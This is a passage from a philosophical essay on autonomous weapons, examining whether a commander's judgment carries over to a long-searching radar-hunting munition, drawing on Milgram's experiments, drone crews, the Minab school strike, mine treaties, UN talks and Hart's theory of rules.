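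Skerker and colleagues try to draw the line elsewhere, using the example of a missile officer on a submarine. They grant that long-range killing makes it easier to avoid feeling the value of a life, since the officer doesn't see what the missile does, but they think the officer can still grapple with the weight of the decision. Part of that weight comes from knowing that the officer's own side could be attacked in the same way, and that foreigners value their lives as much as the officer values his or her own. In their view, the officer doesn't need to know the victim's life story, only that the victim is a human being of equal worth, and may need a quiet moment after the killing.

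The commander who launches the radar hunter could also be vulnerable to attack, understand what death means to a radar crew and need a quiet moment. If these capacities are enough for the submarine officer, distance and anonymity can't disqualify the commander. The other argument, based on the rights that soldiers cede, concerns the machine's status and would apply just as much if the machine flew only 200 metres.

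The submarine officer is also a less obvious model of judgment than the example implies, because staff ashore usually plan such strikes and the officer who fires may know little more than a set of coordinates. If anyone weighed the danger to the school, it was probably an analyst looking at a photograph. The officer may feel the gravity of killing but know too little to judge the strike, while the analyst may have judged it very carefully without feeling that gravity.

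### What distance takes away

Distance might still worsen people's judgment. Someone who would never stab a radar operator could plausibly launch a munition at one without much thought. The most famous evidence comes from the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram began at Yale in 1961.

Milgram told each volunteer to act as a "teacher" and give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. When volunteers hesitated, an experimenter told them to go on. Milgram counted how many continued to 450 volts, and he varied how close the volunteers were to the learner and what they could see and hear.

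The following figures come from Macmillan's textbook table *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, except the last, which comes from Stuart Miller's *Behaviour Change* (2014).

| Where the learner was | What the volunteer perceived | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Another room | Nothing (pilot study) | 100% |
| Another room | Pounding on the wall, then silence | 65% |
| Another room | Shouted protests, then silence | 62.5% |
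| Same room | The learner, in sight and hearing | 40% |
| Same room | The same, while forcing the learner's hand onto the shock plate | 30% |

The first three rows are the most useful for separating distance from perception. The learner was in another room in all three, but obedience fell by 35 percentage points once volunteers could hear him pounding on the wall. Bringing him into the same room lowered it by another 22.5 points. That change also let the volunteers see him, so it is unclear whether distance or sight mattered.

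Milgram used 40 volunteers in each of the four main conditions, so the difference between pounding and shouting is one person, and the difference between sharing a room and using force is four. Chance could easily produce either. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb points out in Medical Xpress (2024) that Milgram ran the conditions as separate experiments at different times and then compared them, so something other than distance may have varied. Grzyb also notes that the volunteers were all men, though Macmillan's table gives the same 65% for women in a version where the learner was in another room.

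Milgram also varied the volunteers' role. When they only helped with the procedure and somebody else delivered the shock, 92.5% stayed to the end. This role may be closer to that of an operator who enters the settings and lets a munition do the rest. It is less like the commander's, because a commander gives the orders, as the experimenter did, and Milgram did not test how experimenters felt about the learner.

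Drone crews provide a different kind of evidence because they are very far from the people they kill but watch them closely. Campo (2015), an American officer who studied them, writes that the pilot positions the aircraft and releases the weapon while a sensor operator keeps the camera on the target and, if necessary, guides the weapon with a laser. Both watch the video throughout. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Playing Around*, every pilot in Campo's year-long study said the job was not like a game, and about 74% of those interviewed reported an emotional reaction to their first strike.

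Drone operators can watch a target for much longer than the strike takes. The Intercept (2021), reviewing Wayne Phelps's book of interviews with drone operators, reports that some followed a target for months, learned his habits and came to recognize his family before killing him, and that some formed one-sided attachments to the people they watched. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) describes crews who must keep the camera on the scene after the explosion, while survivors carry away the wounded and collect the dead. It reports that 4.3% of the Air Force drone operators in one study had moderate to severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress. That is lower than the 10–18% reported among service members returning from deployment, but still notable for people who were in no physical danger.

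*The Distance Paradox*, an article in the Royal Air Force's journal, observes that physical and psychological distance used to increase together as weapons improved. Video links changed this, and a Reaper drone crew thousands of kilometres away may see more of a man's life than an infantryman who shoots at him from across a valley.

The crews' distress is only indirect evidence about judgment. Campo cites an earlier study in which 14–26% of drone crews suffered from emotional exhaustion, mainly because of shift work and long hours. People can also feel terrible about killings they never saw. Alexander, an American naval officer, argues in *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025) that those who use autonomous weapons may feel morally responsible for what the weapons do, much as a commander does for a Marine who commits a crime out of sight. His argument is theoretical but plausible. However, feeling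 guilty afterward doesn't supply a judgment that nobody made at the time.

Watching a target does not guarantee good judgment either. On 29 August 2021, American personnel followed a white car around Kabul by drone for about eight hours and wrongly decided that its driver was preparing a bomb attack. They killed ten civilians, including seven children and the driver, who worked for an aid organisation.

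Not perceiving the target seems to matter much more than being far from it. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell sharply once volunteers could hear the learner, even though the distance hadn't changed, and drone crews still react strongly from another continent. Perception matters to the transmission claim mainly because it gives someone a chance to discover that the plan doesn't suit what is there. The commander of the radar hunt lacks that chance because no one is looking at the radar, and moving to the edge of the box wouldn't change that. Someone watching video from a camera on the munition could restore the chance from any distance, as long as they had the time and authority to call off the attack.

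### Killing by category

A camera does not answer the objection that the commander has no particular victim in mind, because it shows people only after somebody has decided what kind of people to look for. Neil Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), argue that killing people by category is itself a moral danger. They accept that soldiers commit many atrocities out of rage, as defenders of autonomous weapons often point out. But they think these defenders overlook dispassionate killing, in which people sort others into categories and kill them as a matter of routine.

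Renic and Schwarz give examples from several wars. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and soldiers treated almost anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. In the American drone programme, a source said, analysts stopped using a man's name and called him a "selector". Renic and Schwarz also discuss the century's genocides. They claim that the same process operates in a milder form with autonomous weapons, though they say these weapons are not morally close to genocide.

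Renic and Schwarz argue that killing people by category harms both the targets and the killers. Fixed categories hide differences that might show that a particular person should not be a target. The killers also stop exercising judgment, which Renic and Schwarz explain with three conditions that the psychologist Herbert Kelman thought weaken moral restraint: authorities approve the violence, routine removes the occasions for asking questions, and the killers stop seeing their victims as human. A machine that classifies targets creates something like all three conditions, since operators tend to defer to it, have little left to decide, and are shown people as objects it has already sorted.

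The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller says that autonomous weapons "simply execute the targeting rules that humans have programmed into them". Renic and Schwarz call such observations true but incomplete, partly because engineers have to train the systems as well as program them. Their objection would remain even if the weapon executed a human rule perfectly, because the rule would still treat the corporal as one more instance of a type.

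The best reply to this objection is that decent soldiers also kill by category. The laws of war permit attacks on combatants because they are combatants, whatever their personal circumstances or willingness to fight. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that armies have always used uniforms and insignia to classify people, and that systematic rules also restrain violence. The laws of war also protect medics, prisoners and the wounded as categories, including those whom an individual enemy might hate.

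Nagel's essay supports this answer, though critics of autonomous weapons often cite it. He objects to especially cruel weapons because they attack "the men, not the soldiers". Our conflict with an enemy soldier is over the threat he poses, not the rest of his life. A commander who sent a missile after the corporal because of a personal grudge would have a particular victim in mind, but would show less respect than one who wanted only to stop the radar.

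On this view, the problem in Vietnam was the category used to identify enemies. Wearing black clothes doesn't make anyone dangerous, and judging soldiers by body count rewarded them for counting doubtful cases as enemies. "Operating an enemy air-defence radar" is a much better category because it is based on the threat itself. I think this is the right reply to the claim that killing by category is always wrong.

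It does not refute their more modest point that even a good category will sometimes include someone it shouldn't, and that somebody has to be in a position to notice when it does.

Their history also suggests that categories tend to widen. Officials first justified the drone programme as a way to kill confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but according to the journalist Ryan Devereaux it ended up killing "a never-ending stream of nobodies". Crews were watching those people on video, so human perception did not prevent the widening. An autonomous weapon might even resist it in one respect, since boredom or anger can't loosen a fixed target profile during a mission. But people can still loosen the next profile, and they may find that easier if no crew has to watch the results.

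Scale makes this more serious. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that AI systems which recommend targets to human commanders increase the speed and number of attacks on lawful targets. Autonomous weapons could increase both further, because a commander can approve one target description for any number of munitions. If a commander launches fifty, and each destroys a radar and its crew of three, the commander has killed 150 people with a single general intention. The munitions also share any error in the description. If it wrongly covers radars that the enemy has handed over to civilian airports, all fifty will treat those airports as targets, whereas fifty pilots would probably have made different mistakes.

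## Time between the decision and the strike

A target description shared by fifty munitions can become wrong after the commander launches them. For example, a description that was sound at 09:00 becomes dangerous if the enemy hands its old radars over to civilian airports at noon.

Delay causes two separate problems. The commander's information becomes outdated as the situation changes, and after some point the commander can no longer change the decision, whatever they learn.

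Either loss can happen without the other. A bomber pilot may be relying on a five-year-old photograph of the target but can turn back until the last second. A soldier who has just looked into a trench and thrown a grenade has fresh information but cannot stop the grenade. The radar hunt can involve both losses. If the munition strikes at 14:40, the reconnaissance behind the strike is nearly six hours old, and if the munition has no radio link, nobody has been able to stop it since 09:00.

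Restoring only the commander's information or only the link to the munition does little good. The commander cannot act on new photographs without a link, and has no reason to use even a perfect radio link without new information.

### The person who can still decline

In *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, Leveringhaus (2013) played down the complaint that machines should not choose whom to kill. He wrote that soldiers don't choose their targets either, because they act under orders, and that people would similarly program a weapon to attack particular targets. One of his examples closely resembles the radar hunt: Taranis, an experimental British aircraft that he described as tracking the signals of radar stations and destroying them without an operator's help.

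Leveringhaus later developed a stronger objection in his 2016 book *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons*, based on the value of human agency, by which he means mainly the ability to do otherwise. A soldier with a lawful target in the sights can still decide not to shoot, perhaps out of pity or because one more death seems pointless. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone can do the same. Once people have programmed and released an autonomous weapon, nobody can make that choice, and Leveringhaus thinks something valuable is missing even if the weapon kills only legitimate targets.

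This is compatible with what he wrote in 2013. Orders determine who picks the target, but the person who receives them may still refuse to carry them out, as some officers did near Kafr Qasim.

The objection also bears on the transmission claim. The commander may still stand by the order at 14:40, but the strike would go ahead even if they had come to regret it at noon. Unlike a pilot's strike, which depends on what the pilot thinks at that moment, the munition's strike depends only on what the commander thought before launch.

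A person's ability to show mercy matters more in some cases than in others. Someone who can choose mercy can also choose to fire when they should hold back, so a machine that removes that choice also prevents some massacres. People also need something to prompt them to stop. Milgram's volunteers could stop whenever they liked, but virtually none did in the pilot study, where they neither saw nor heard the learner. A pilot 5,000 metres above a radar vehicle can't see its crew's faces, and may be no more likely than the munition to spare them. Leveringhaus's argument is much stronger against weapons that hunt people in the open, where a soldier might see a man washing his shirt and decide to leave him alone.

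### Missiles in flight

Defenders reply that every missile in flight has the same defect. Nobody can call back a shell after firing it, and few people think this makes artillery wrong.

The reply shows that irrevocability alone can't make autonomous weapons objectionable, but the length of time between the decision and the strike matters. A rifle bullet usually arrives within a second or two, and a shell fired at a target 20 km away lands after roughly a minute. A Tomahawk cruise missile, flying at about 880 km/h, takes a little over an hour to cover 1,000 km. The radar hunter may search for six hours, and a landmine can stay active for decades. In the minute before a shell lands, its crew will rarely learn anything that would have changed their minds, but a commander could learn a great deal in six hours.

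Physics also sets the shell's one-minute flight time, but the commander chooses six hours for the munition and could have chosen one hour. Armed forces consider it a defect that a weapon can't be called off or redirected after launch, and they fix it where they can. Newer Tomahawk missiles, for example, carry a satellite link that lets controllers send them to a different target in flight.

Leveringhaus's objection therefore also applies to missiles, though usually with less force. It is stronger the longer nobody can intervene and the more likely it is that somebody would have found a reason to.

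### Deciding in advance on purpose

A long gap between decision and strike can also have advantages. A person at the trigger may have only seconds to decide, and people often judge badly in that time. Training can speed up gut reactions to some extent, but not deliberation. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, therefore proposes that when fighting moves too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that nobody can stay alert, commanders deliberate beforehand and record the result in an "advance control directive".

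Commanders would prepare by working with the weapon in trials and simulations. A simulation could slow down a cyberattack and the weapon's response until people could work through each decision, or compress weeks of underwater patrol into a few eventful minutes. A commander with this preparation would know far more about the weapon than one who had only entered a geographic area and a time limit. That knowledge would greatly strengthen the first premise of the transmission claim.

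Devitt takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients record what doctors should do if they can no longer decide for themselves. These decisions can go out of date, so in England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance refusal of treatment does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the patient did not anticipate current circumstances that would have affected the decision. A doctor at the bedside can therefore compare the document with the facts and set it aside if it no longer applies.

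A doctor can judge whether a patient's advance directive still applies, but nobody fills that role for a munition once it enters the target area. The munition can check only for exceptions that someone anticipated and that its sensors can detect, while the medical rule concerns unforeseen circumstances. The commander is also making a decision about other people's bodies, whereas a patient's directive covers only the patient's own.

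### When to reopen a settled question

Still, it would be unreasonable to expect commanders to keep every decision open. The philosopher Michael Bratman explains why in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On his account, people who intend to do something, unlike people who merely want to, treat the question as settled and make further plans around it. Those who work with them can do the same. This works only if intentions resist reconsideration. The helicopter crews are counting on the radar hunt, and they could not plan around it if the commander reopened the question every ten minutes.

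Bratman asks whether a person has reasonable habits of reconsidering and not reconsidering, given how such habits tend to work out for people with limited time and attention, rather than whether reconsidering would have helped in a particular case. A commander who does not reconsider a sound order can therefore be rational even when doing so would have saved lives. But reasonable habits include reconsidering when an assumption behind the plan turns out to be false.

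In Bratman's account, intentions are stable but people can still revise them, and defenders can use the first point more easily than the second. A driver who has settled on the coast road doesn't keep comparing routes, but will turn round on seeing that the road has collapsed. Launching a munition that nobody can recall is more like what Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected his judgment to get worse once he heard the Sirens. A commander who expected to be exhausted or furious by the afternoon might have a similar reason. Usually, though, armies accept the loss of contact because the enemy jams their radios, which is no reason to trust the morning's judgment over the afternoon's.

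In 1991 the computer scientists David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested a similar trade-off with simulated agents, which scored points by filling holes that appeared and vanished on a grid. Bold agents finished each plan before thinking again, while cautious ones reconsidered after every step. When the grid changed slowly, the bold agents did better because the cautious ones wasted time deliberating. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents tended to do better. A commander who launches a munition without a radio link has to act like the boldest agents, because the decision can't be revised after launch. That may be sensible for half a minute over open water, but for six hours it depends on how fast things change in the target area.

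### How fast a judgment goes out of date

A simple model gives a feel for this. Call something a disqualifying change if it happens after launch and would have led the commander to forbid a strike somewhere in the box. For example, a family might take shelter beside one of the radars. Suppose such changes arrive at a steady average rate *r* of 0.1 an hour, or one every ten hours. If they arrive independently of one another, the chance of at least one within *t* hours is

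*1 − e^(−rt)*.

If the weapon detects a share *d* of these changes and holds its fire when it does, undetected changes occur at a rate of *(1 − d)r*, and the same formula applies with this rate in place of *r*.

| Time since launch | Chance of at least one disqualifying change | Chance of at least one that the weapon misses, if it detects nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 10% | 1% |
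| 6 hours | 45% | 6% |
| 24 hours | 91% | 21% |

A commander willing to accept a 5% chance of an undetected change could let a munition that detects no changes search for about half an hour, and one that detects nine in ten search for just over five hours. Good sensors can therefore reduce this risk as much as a very short time limit.

These figures are the chances that the commander's permission has gone out of date somewhere in the box. The chance of a wrongful strike is lower. If the undetected change affects one of four radars, and the munition is equally likely to attack any of them, the 6% chance of outdated permission becomes about a 1.5% chance of a wrongful strike.

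The rate of 0.1 is invented, and the model also makes several assumptions that a real battlefield would break:

- Changes arrive at a steady rate. In fact, children arrive at school at a particular hour, and a ceasefire can disqualify every target at once.
- One change does not cause another. But if one crew abandons its radar because the army is retreating, others probably will too.
- Changes last. Children also go home in the afternoon, so on this point the model exaggerates the danger.
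- The commander's information was perfect at launch. If the last reconnaissance flight was at 06:00, it is nine hours old by 15:00, and the chance of a change since then is 59%.
- The weapon has the same chance of detecting every change. A munition that cannot recognise schools will miss all of them, however many times it looks.

The last assumption matters particularly when people rely on detection to justify a long search. If a weapon missed one change in ten purely by chance, a second look would cut the misses to one in a hundred. But if it misses one in ten because a tenth of all changes are of a kind it cannot detect, a second look will catch none of them, and fifty munitions of the same type will all miss the same changes.

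A larger area raises the rate because there are more places where something can happen. The box measures 20 km by 20 km. If changes are spread evenly over the ground, doubling each side to 40 km gives four times the area and a rate of 0.4 an hour. The chance of at least one change within six hours then rises from 45% to 91%, the same as for a whole day over the original box. Shrinking the box to 10 km by 10 km lowers the six-hour chance to 14%. In this model, the chance depends only on the area multiplied by the time, so a limit on duration achieves little if the commander can make up for it by drawing a larger box. Real ground is uneven, and there may be more changes in an hour in a square kilometre of town than in a month in a square kilometre of desert.

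How quickly the judgment goes out of date also depends on the type of target. A warship will still be a warship a few hours later, but a lorry that carried ammunition in the morning may be carrying a family in the afternoon.

### The school in Minab

Strikes on targets that people have chosen can also rely on old information. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, though totals in other reports vary. The law and policy journal Just Security identified the weapon as the Tomahawk, which flies to a place that people have chosen and so is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

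American records had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had become a school years before the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old images, and nobody updated the database. The school was not hard to find. A Reuters investigation, published in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found traces of it online going back years.

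People still dispute the causes. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and the article adds that reviewers who didn't compare new satellite pictures with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Just Security describes a preliminary American inquiry that blamed outdated target coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN in July that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

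In September, Bloomberg reported the findings of an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan's summary lists flawed intelligence, old satellite pictures, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the American coverage, adds that pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. It also reports that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven, the targeting software made by Palantir, to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

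The Pentagon has been slow to explain the strike. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off ordering the usual intelligence review. In October, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), advisers to the defence secretary told staff the report would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest.

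Despite their conflicting headlines, these accounts largely agree that the information was years out of date and that people had failed to correct it. They differ on how far reliance on software explains why nobody caught the mistake, which will be hard to settle without the full report. It is quite possible that the people who kept the database failed to correct it and that others assumed the software would detect the error.

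The Minab case supports defenders of autonomous weapons in one respect. People can order a strike based on information that is years old, while a radar-hunting munition responds to a signal being transmitted now. A classroom does not emit an air-defence radar's signal, so the munition would probably have flown past the school. But its sensors detect only radar signals, so they would not detect children in the building next to a real radar.

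Minab also shows that the power to cancel a strike is of little use without new information. An officer able to cancel until the last second would probably have let the strike go ahead, because the records still described a naval facility. A limit on how long a weapon may operate would not have helped either, since the missile's flight was a tiny part of the delay. A time limit meant for cases like this one has to run from when somebody last looked at the target, not from the launch.

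Even slow changes add up when a target list goes unchecked for years. If one in fifty sites on the list changed its use each year, about 13% of the entries would be wrong after seven years.

### One hour for drifting mines

The practical answer to both losses is to limit how long a weapon may operate, over what area and against what. States first did this for mines at sea. Both navies laid mines during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and those that broke loose kept sinking merchant ships and fishing boats after the war ended. A Hague Convention of 1907 therefore forbade unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them.

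The hour starts when control is lost, so the rule deals directly with the second kind of loss. It also limits the area the mine could reach. A mine drifting at one knot in an unknown direction could be anywhere within about 11 square kilometres after an hour and about 6,200 after a day, because the area grows with the square of the time. The same convention set no such deadline for anchored mines, which stay where they are laid, and required only that they become harmless if they break loose.

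The modern limits for landmines are much looser. The 1996 amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets them for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

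The protocol's time limits are meant to protect people who return to their fields after a battle, and they do little to keep a commander's judgment up to date. At the hypothetical rate of 0.1 disqualifying changes an hour, the expected number over 30 days is 72. Anyone who cites the protocol as a precedent for autonomous weapons should therefore choose far shorter periods.

### Limits without numbers

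The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons ties the time and area of each attack to what commanders and operators intend, without giving a figure like the Hague hour. It also requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". American diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and setting.

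They have a point, since an hour may be far too long in a city and needlessly short in the middle of an ocean. The Hague rule could give a number because it covered one simple device in one kind of place. But the directive only requires a weapon to stay within what its users intended, and it sets no outer limit on what they may intend. Commanders who intend a weapon to search for a month meet the requirement if it stops after a month.

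In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that the key issue is whether machines help to "effectuate" the intentions of commanders and operators. This is close to an official statement of the transmission claim, although it concerns intentions more than judgment. It leaves open which intention counts. Suppose that at 09:00 the commander wanted the radars destroyed, but by noon would have wanted the munition back. An engineer could reasonably call a strike at 14:40 a success, although it carries out the first intention and defeats the second.

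The Red Cross wants firmer limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of attacks, and on the situations in which armed forces may use these weapons (RCRC Conference, 2022). In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature. According to Devitt, the ICRC also calls for effective human supervision, with a way to step in and switch the weapon off in time.

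Under the model, the restriction on targets seems well founded, because objects that are military by nature usually stay military for months or years, whereas a person can stop being a lawful target in the second it takes to surrender. The rule therefore keeps autonomous weapons from depending on the facts that change fastest. The radar hunt would pass this part of the test, since a military radar is military by nature, but it might well fail the rest because it lasts six hours and covers 400 square kilometres of inhabited land. The crews inside the radars would benefit less from the rule, because their status can change as quickly as that of soldiers in the open and the munition responds only to the signal.

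Supervision addresses the second loss more directly than a deadline does, because it keeps the decision open. Armed forces will also find this demand the hardest to accept, because jamming is one of their main reasons for wanting autonomous weapons. Where no communications link can be maintained, a short time limit is the best substitute, because it at least returns the decision to a person soon.

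### The UN talks

States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the same convention that produced the mines protocol. In 2023 their expert group agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group later worked from a draft that its chair kept revising. In the version of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the measures that states should take include:

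- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys or disables itself
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- keeping the weapon within a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects

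Limiting the number of attacks usefully adds to the older ideas because it caps the damage when a target description goes out of date. A munition allowed only one strike can carry out at most one mistaken attack before someone has to reconsider.

The restriction on changing mission parameters supports the third premise because it prevents the weapon from replacing the commander's choices with its own. But a weapon with evidence that its parameters are out of date must wait for a person to make any significant change. A weapon that could only narrow its parameters, for instance by shrinking the box around a town, would be much less dangerous than one that could widen them, and a future text could treat the two differently. None of the four measures limits how old the information may be when a weapon sets off, so a ten-minute mission based on a seven-year-old photograph could satisfy every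 limit on time, area and number of attacks.

The draft also states that a weapon can count as autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. According to a United Nations transcript, just before states adopted the group's final report in September 2026, the chair drew a related distinction between two kinds of attack. In the first, the planners have settled on a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. In the second, they have given the weapon a category, and it determines which objects in the category to attack. A weapon used in the second way remains within the group's description of an autonomous weapon. The radar hunt clearly belongs to the second kind. So the diplomats recognised that a general intention differs from a choice of target, though they did not conclude that acting on a general intention is wrong.

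At the same meeting, Turkey said for the record that it understood the text not to rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". It added that references to human judgment and control do not require constant, direct control over a weapon. At a later meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria, which wants a treaty, said that a few delegations had proposed many last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that the outcome fell well below its expectations. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take.

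The disagreement continued at the review conference in Geneva. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the conference's members gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. One campaign counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding treaty, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed. The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome. The Swiss diplomat who presided defended it as a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. States that want no fixed limit on how long a weapon may search will therefore probably not have to accept one for at least two more years.

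## Facts that arise after launch

Limits on time and area reduce how much can change before a strike, but some things will still change. How much a change weakens the transmission claim depends partly on whether anyone foresaw it. The commander may have planned for it and accounted for it in the weapon's settings, or may have known that such changes happen but had no setting for them. It may also be a type of change that nobody had thought of.

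### A departure, a surrender and a flood

Suppose at 10:15 one of the four radar crews packs up and drives out of the box. The commander expected some crews to move, and drew the eastern edge to exclude a refugee camp beyond it. When the crew starts transmitting again 2 km past the edge, the munition doesn't attack it. Nobody has to make a new decision, because the commander decided at 09:00 what should happen to radars outside the box. All four premises hold. This is probably the strongest case for the transmission claim, because the commander's judgment about the camp has protected people the commander knew nothing about, after a change the commander never heard about.

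Suppose that at 14:30 the crew of the radar by the bridge see a patrol from the commander's side on the far bank and come out with their hands up. In the confusion, nobody switches off the transmitter, and at 14:40 the munition dives at the radar. The commander knew that crews sometimes surrender and would never have wanted to kill a crew that had surrendered. The munition has no setting for surrender and no sensor that could detect a raised hand. The fourth premise fails because the permission to attack no longer applies to these people. The second premise had already failed at launch because the commander's judgment included an exception that the parameters left out.

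A defender might say that the commander knew about this gap and accepted the risk, but accepting the risk only shows that the commander judged the weapon worth using. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, describes a similar choice. An enemy headquarters usually has five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill them all, while a small armed drone that recognises uniforms would probably kill three to five, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood argues that sending the drone is lawful and that bombing the building instead would be illegal. That seems right, and the commander who sends the drone has made a real judgment about the risk. But nobody has judged that a cleaner with a mop is a fair target, and the commander would call the drone off if they could see her.

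In the last case, a dam bursts 30 km away at noon. The enemy uses the air-defence radar on the hill to direct its helicopters as they lift villagers off their roofs. The radar can still guide missiles, and the commander's helicopters are due to collect wounded soldiers at 16:00. Nobody who planned the hunt had thought about floods. It isn't obvious what the commander should do, even with all the facts. Destroying the radar would protect the wounded soldiers but slow the rescue of the villagers. The commander might attack now, wait until 15:30, postpone the evacuation or try to arrange a truce.

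### Hart on unsettled aims

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives two reasons, in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), why no one can write rules detailed enough to settle every case in advance. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and as a result they haven't fully settled what they want.

Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The lawmakers were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and they decided to keep those out for the sake of peace and quiet. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The lawmakers never decided whether to give up a little quiet for children's pleasure, because the question had not occurred to them. Someone now has to choose between the two, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

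Better sensors could help with the lack of foresight, but they would not settle the aim. Even if a munition could detect the flood, the helicopters and the people on the roofs, it would have no judgment from the commander about how to weigh them, because the commander had never compared the safety of the evacuation with the rescue of the villagers. If Hart is right, the first premise fails in this case. The commander made moral judgments at 09:00, but none was about this question, so there was no judgment for the parameters to express or for the weapon to carry. This is a worse problem than an outdated judgment, because the commander never made the judgment at all.

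Hart also says that when people apply a rule to such cases anyway, they pick out some features of the ordinary case and treat anything with those features as covered, whatever else is true of it. He calls this formalism, and says that it settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark". He was criticising a way of reading the law, but his description also fits a target profile very well, although nobody can argue with a profile as they could with a formalist judge.

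There are limits to how far this helps the critics. Hart thought that rules work smoothly in the great majority of cases, and most of the radars that the munition finds will be ordinary ones. Nor does every surprise leave the aim unsettled. If a busload of children broke down next to the radar, the commander might never have imagined it, but any decent commander already thinks that one radar is not worth a busload of children. In that case the judgment exists and the parameters leave it out, as with the surrender. Hart's argument applies when the surprise forces a choice between things that the commander has never had to compare. (Guessing how an absent commander would have chosen is a separate problem.)

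*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts that Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller went further, insisting that the language of a rule can never settle a case by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a working army truck that some people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but one has to know the rule's purpose to tell whether the rule applies. The radar on the hill is more like the truck than the toy car, because it matches the target profile perfectly, so the problem created by the flood is hard to fix by improving the profile.

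If nobody judged the flood case, perhaps nobody is to blame for the strike. The philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015) compare autonomous weapons to bridges in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes, which together make up its tolerance level. If they do this properly and the bridge falls after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, nobody is at fault, because the money needed to make the bridge stronger could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller think the same can be true of deaths that an autonomous weapon causes outside its tolerance level.

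This is a sensible view of blame, but engineers who leave out the 300-year storm know about storms and have decided that this one is too unlikely to justify the expense. In the flood case, nobody made such a decision about radars that direct rescues.

### Duties that need someone to respond

The law of war assumes that facts will change during an attack and that somebody will be able to react. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. Even after the attack has begun, according to the ICRC's summary of the article, the attackers must call it off once it becomes apparent that the law forbids an attack of that type, for example because the target turns out to be civilian. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the laws of war, adds that armies can't rely only on their earlier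 estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground.

A fact can only become apparent to someone. In the radar hunt, the surrender is apparent to the patrol across the river but not to the commander, and neither can stop the munition. It is therefore unclear who has the duty to cancel the attack.

The duty under Article 57 could still belong to the commander. Wood argues that autonomous weapons do not attack anyone, because only people can perform acts. The weapon carries out a process that people started, much as a shell follows its trajectory. On this view, only people can have the duty, and they can fulfil it only while they can still reach the weapon. Nobody can do what Article 57 requires for about a minute after a shell is fired, or for up to six hours after the munition is launched. It would be odd if commanders could escape the duty by choosing a weapon without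 a radio. Wood could fairly reply that the duties before launch then become stricter, but even the strictest check at 09:00 would not have revealed a surrender at 14:30.

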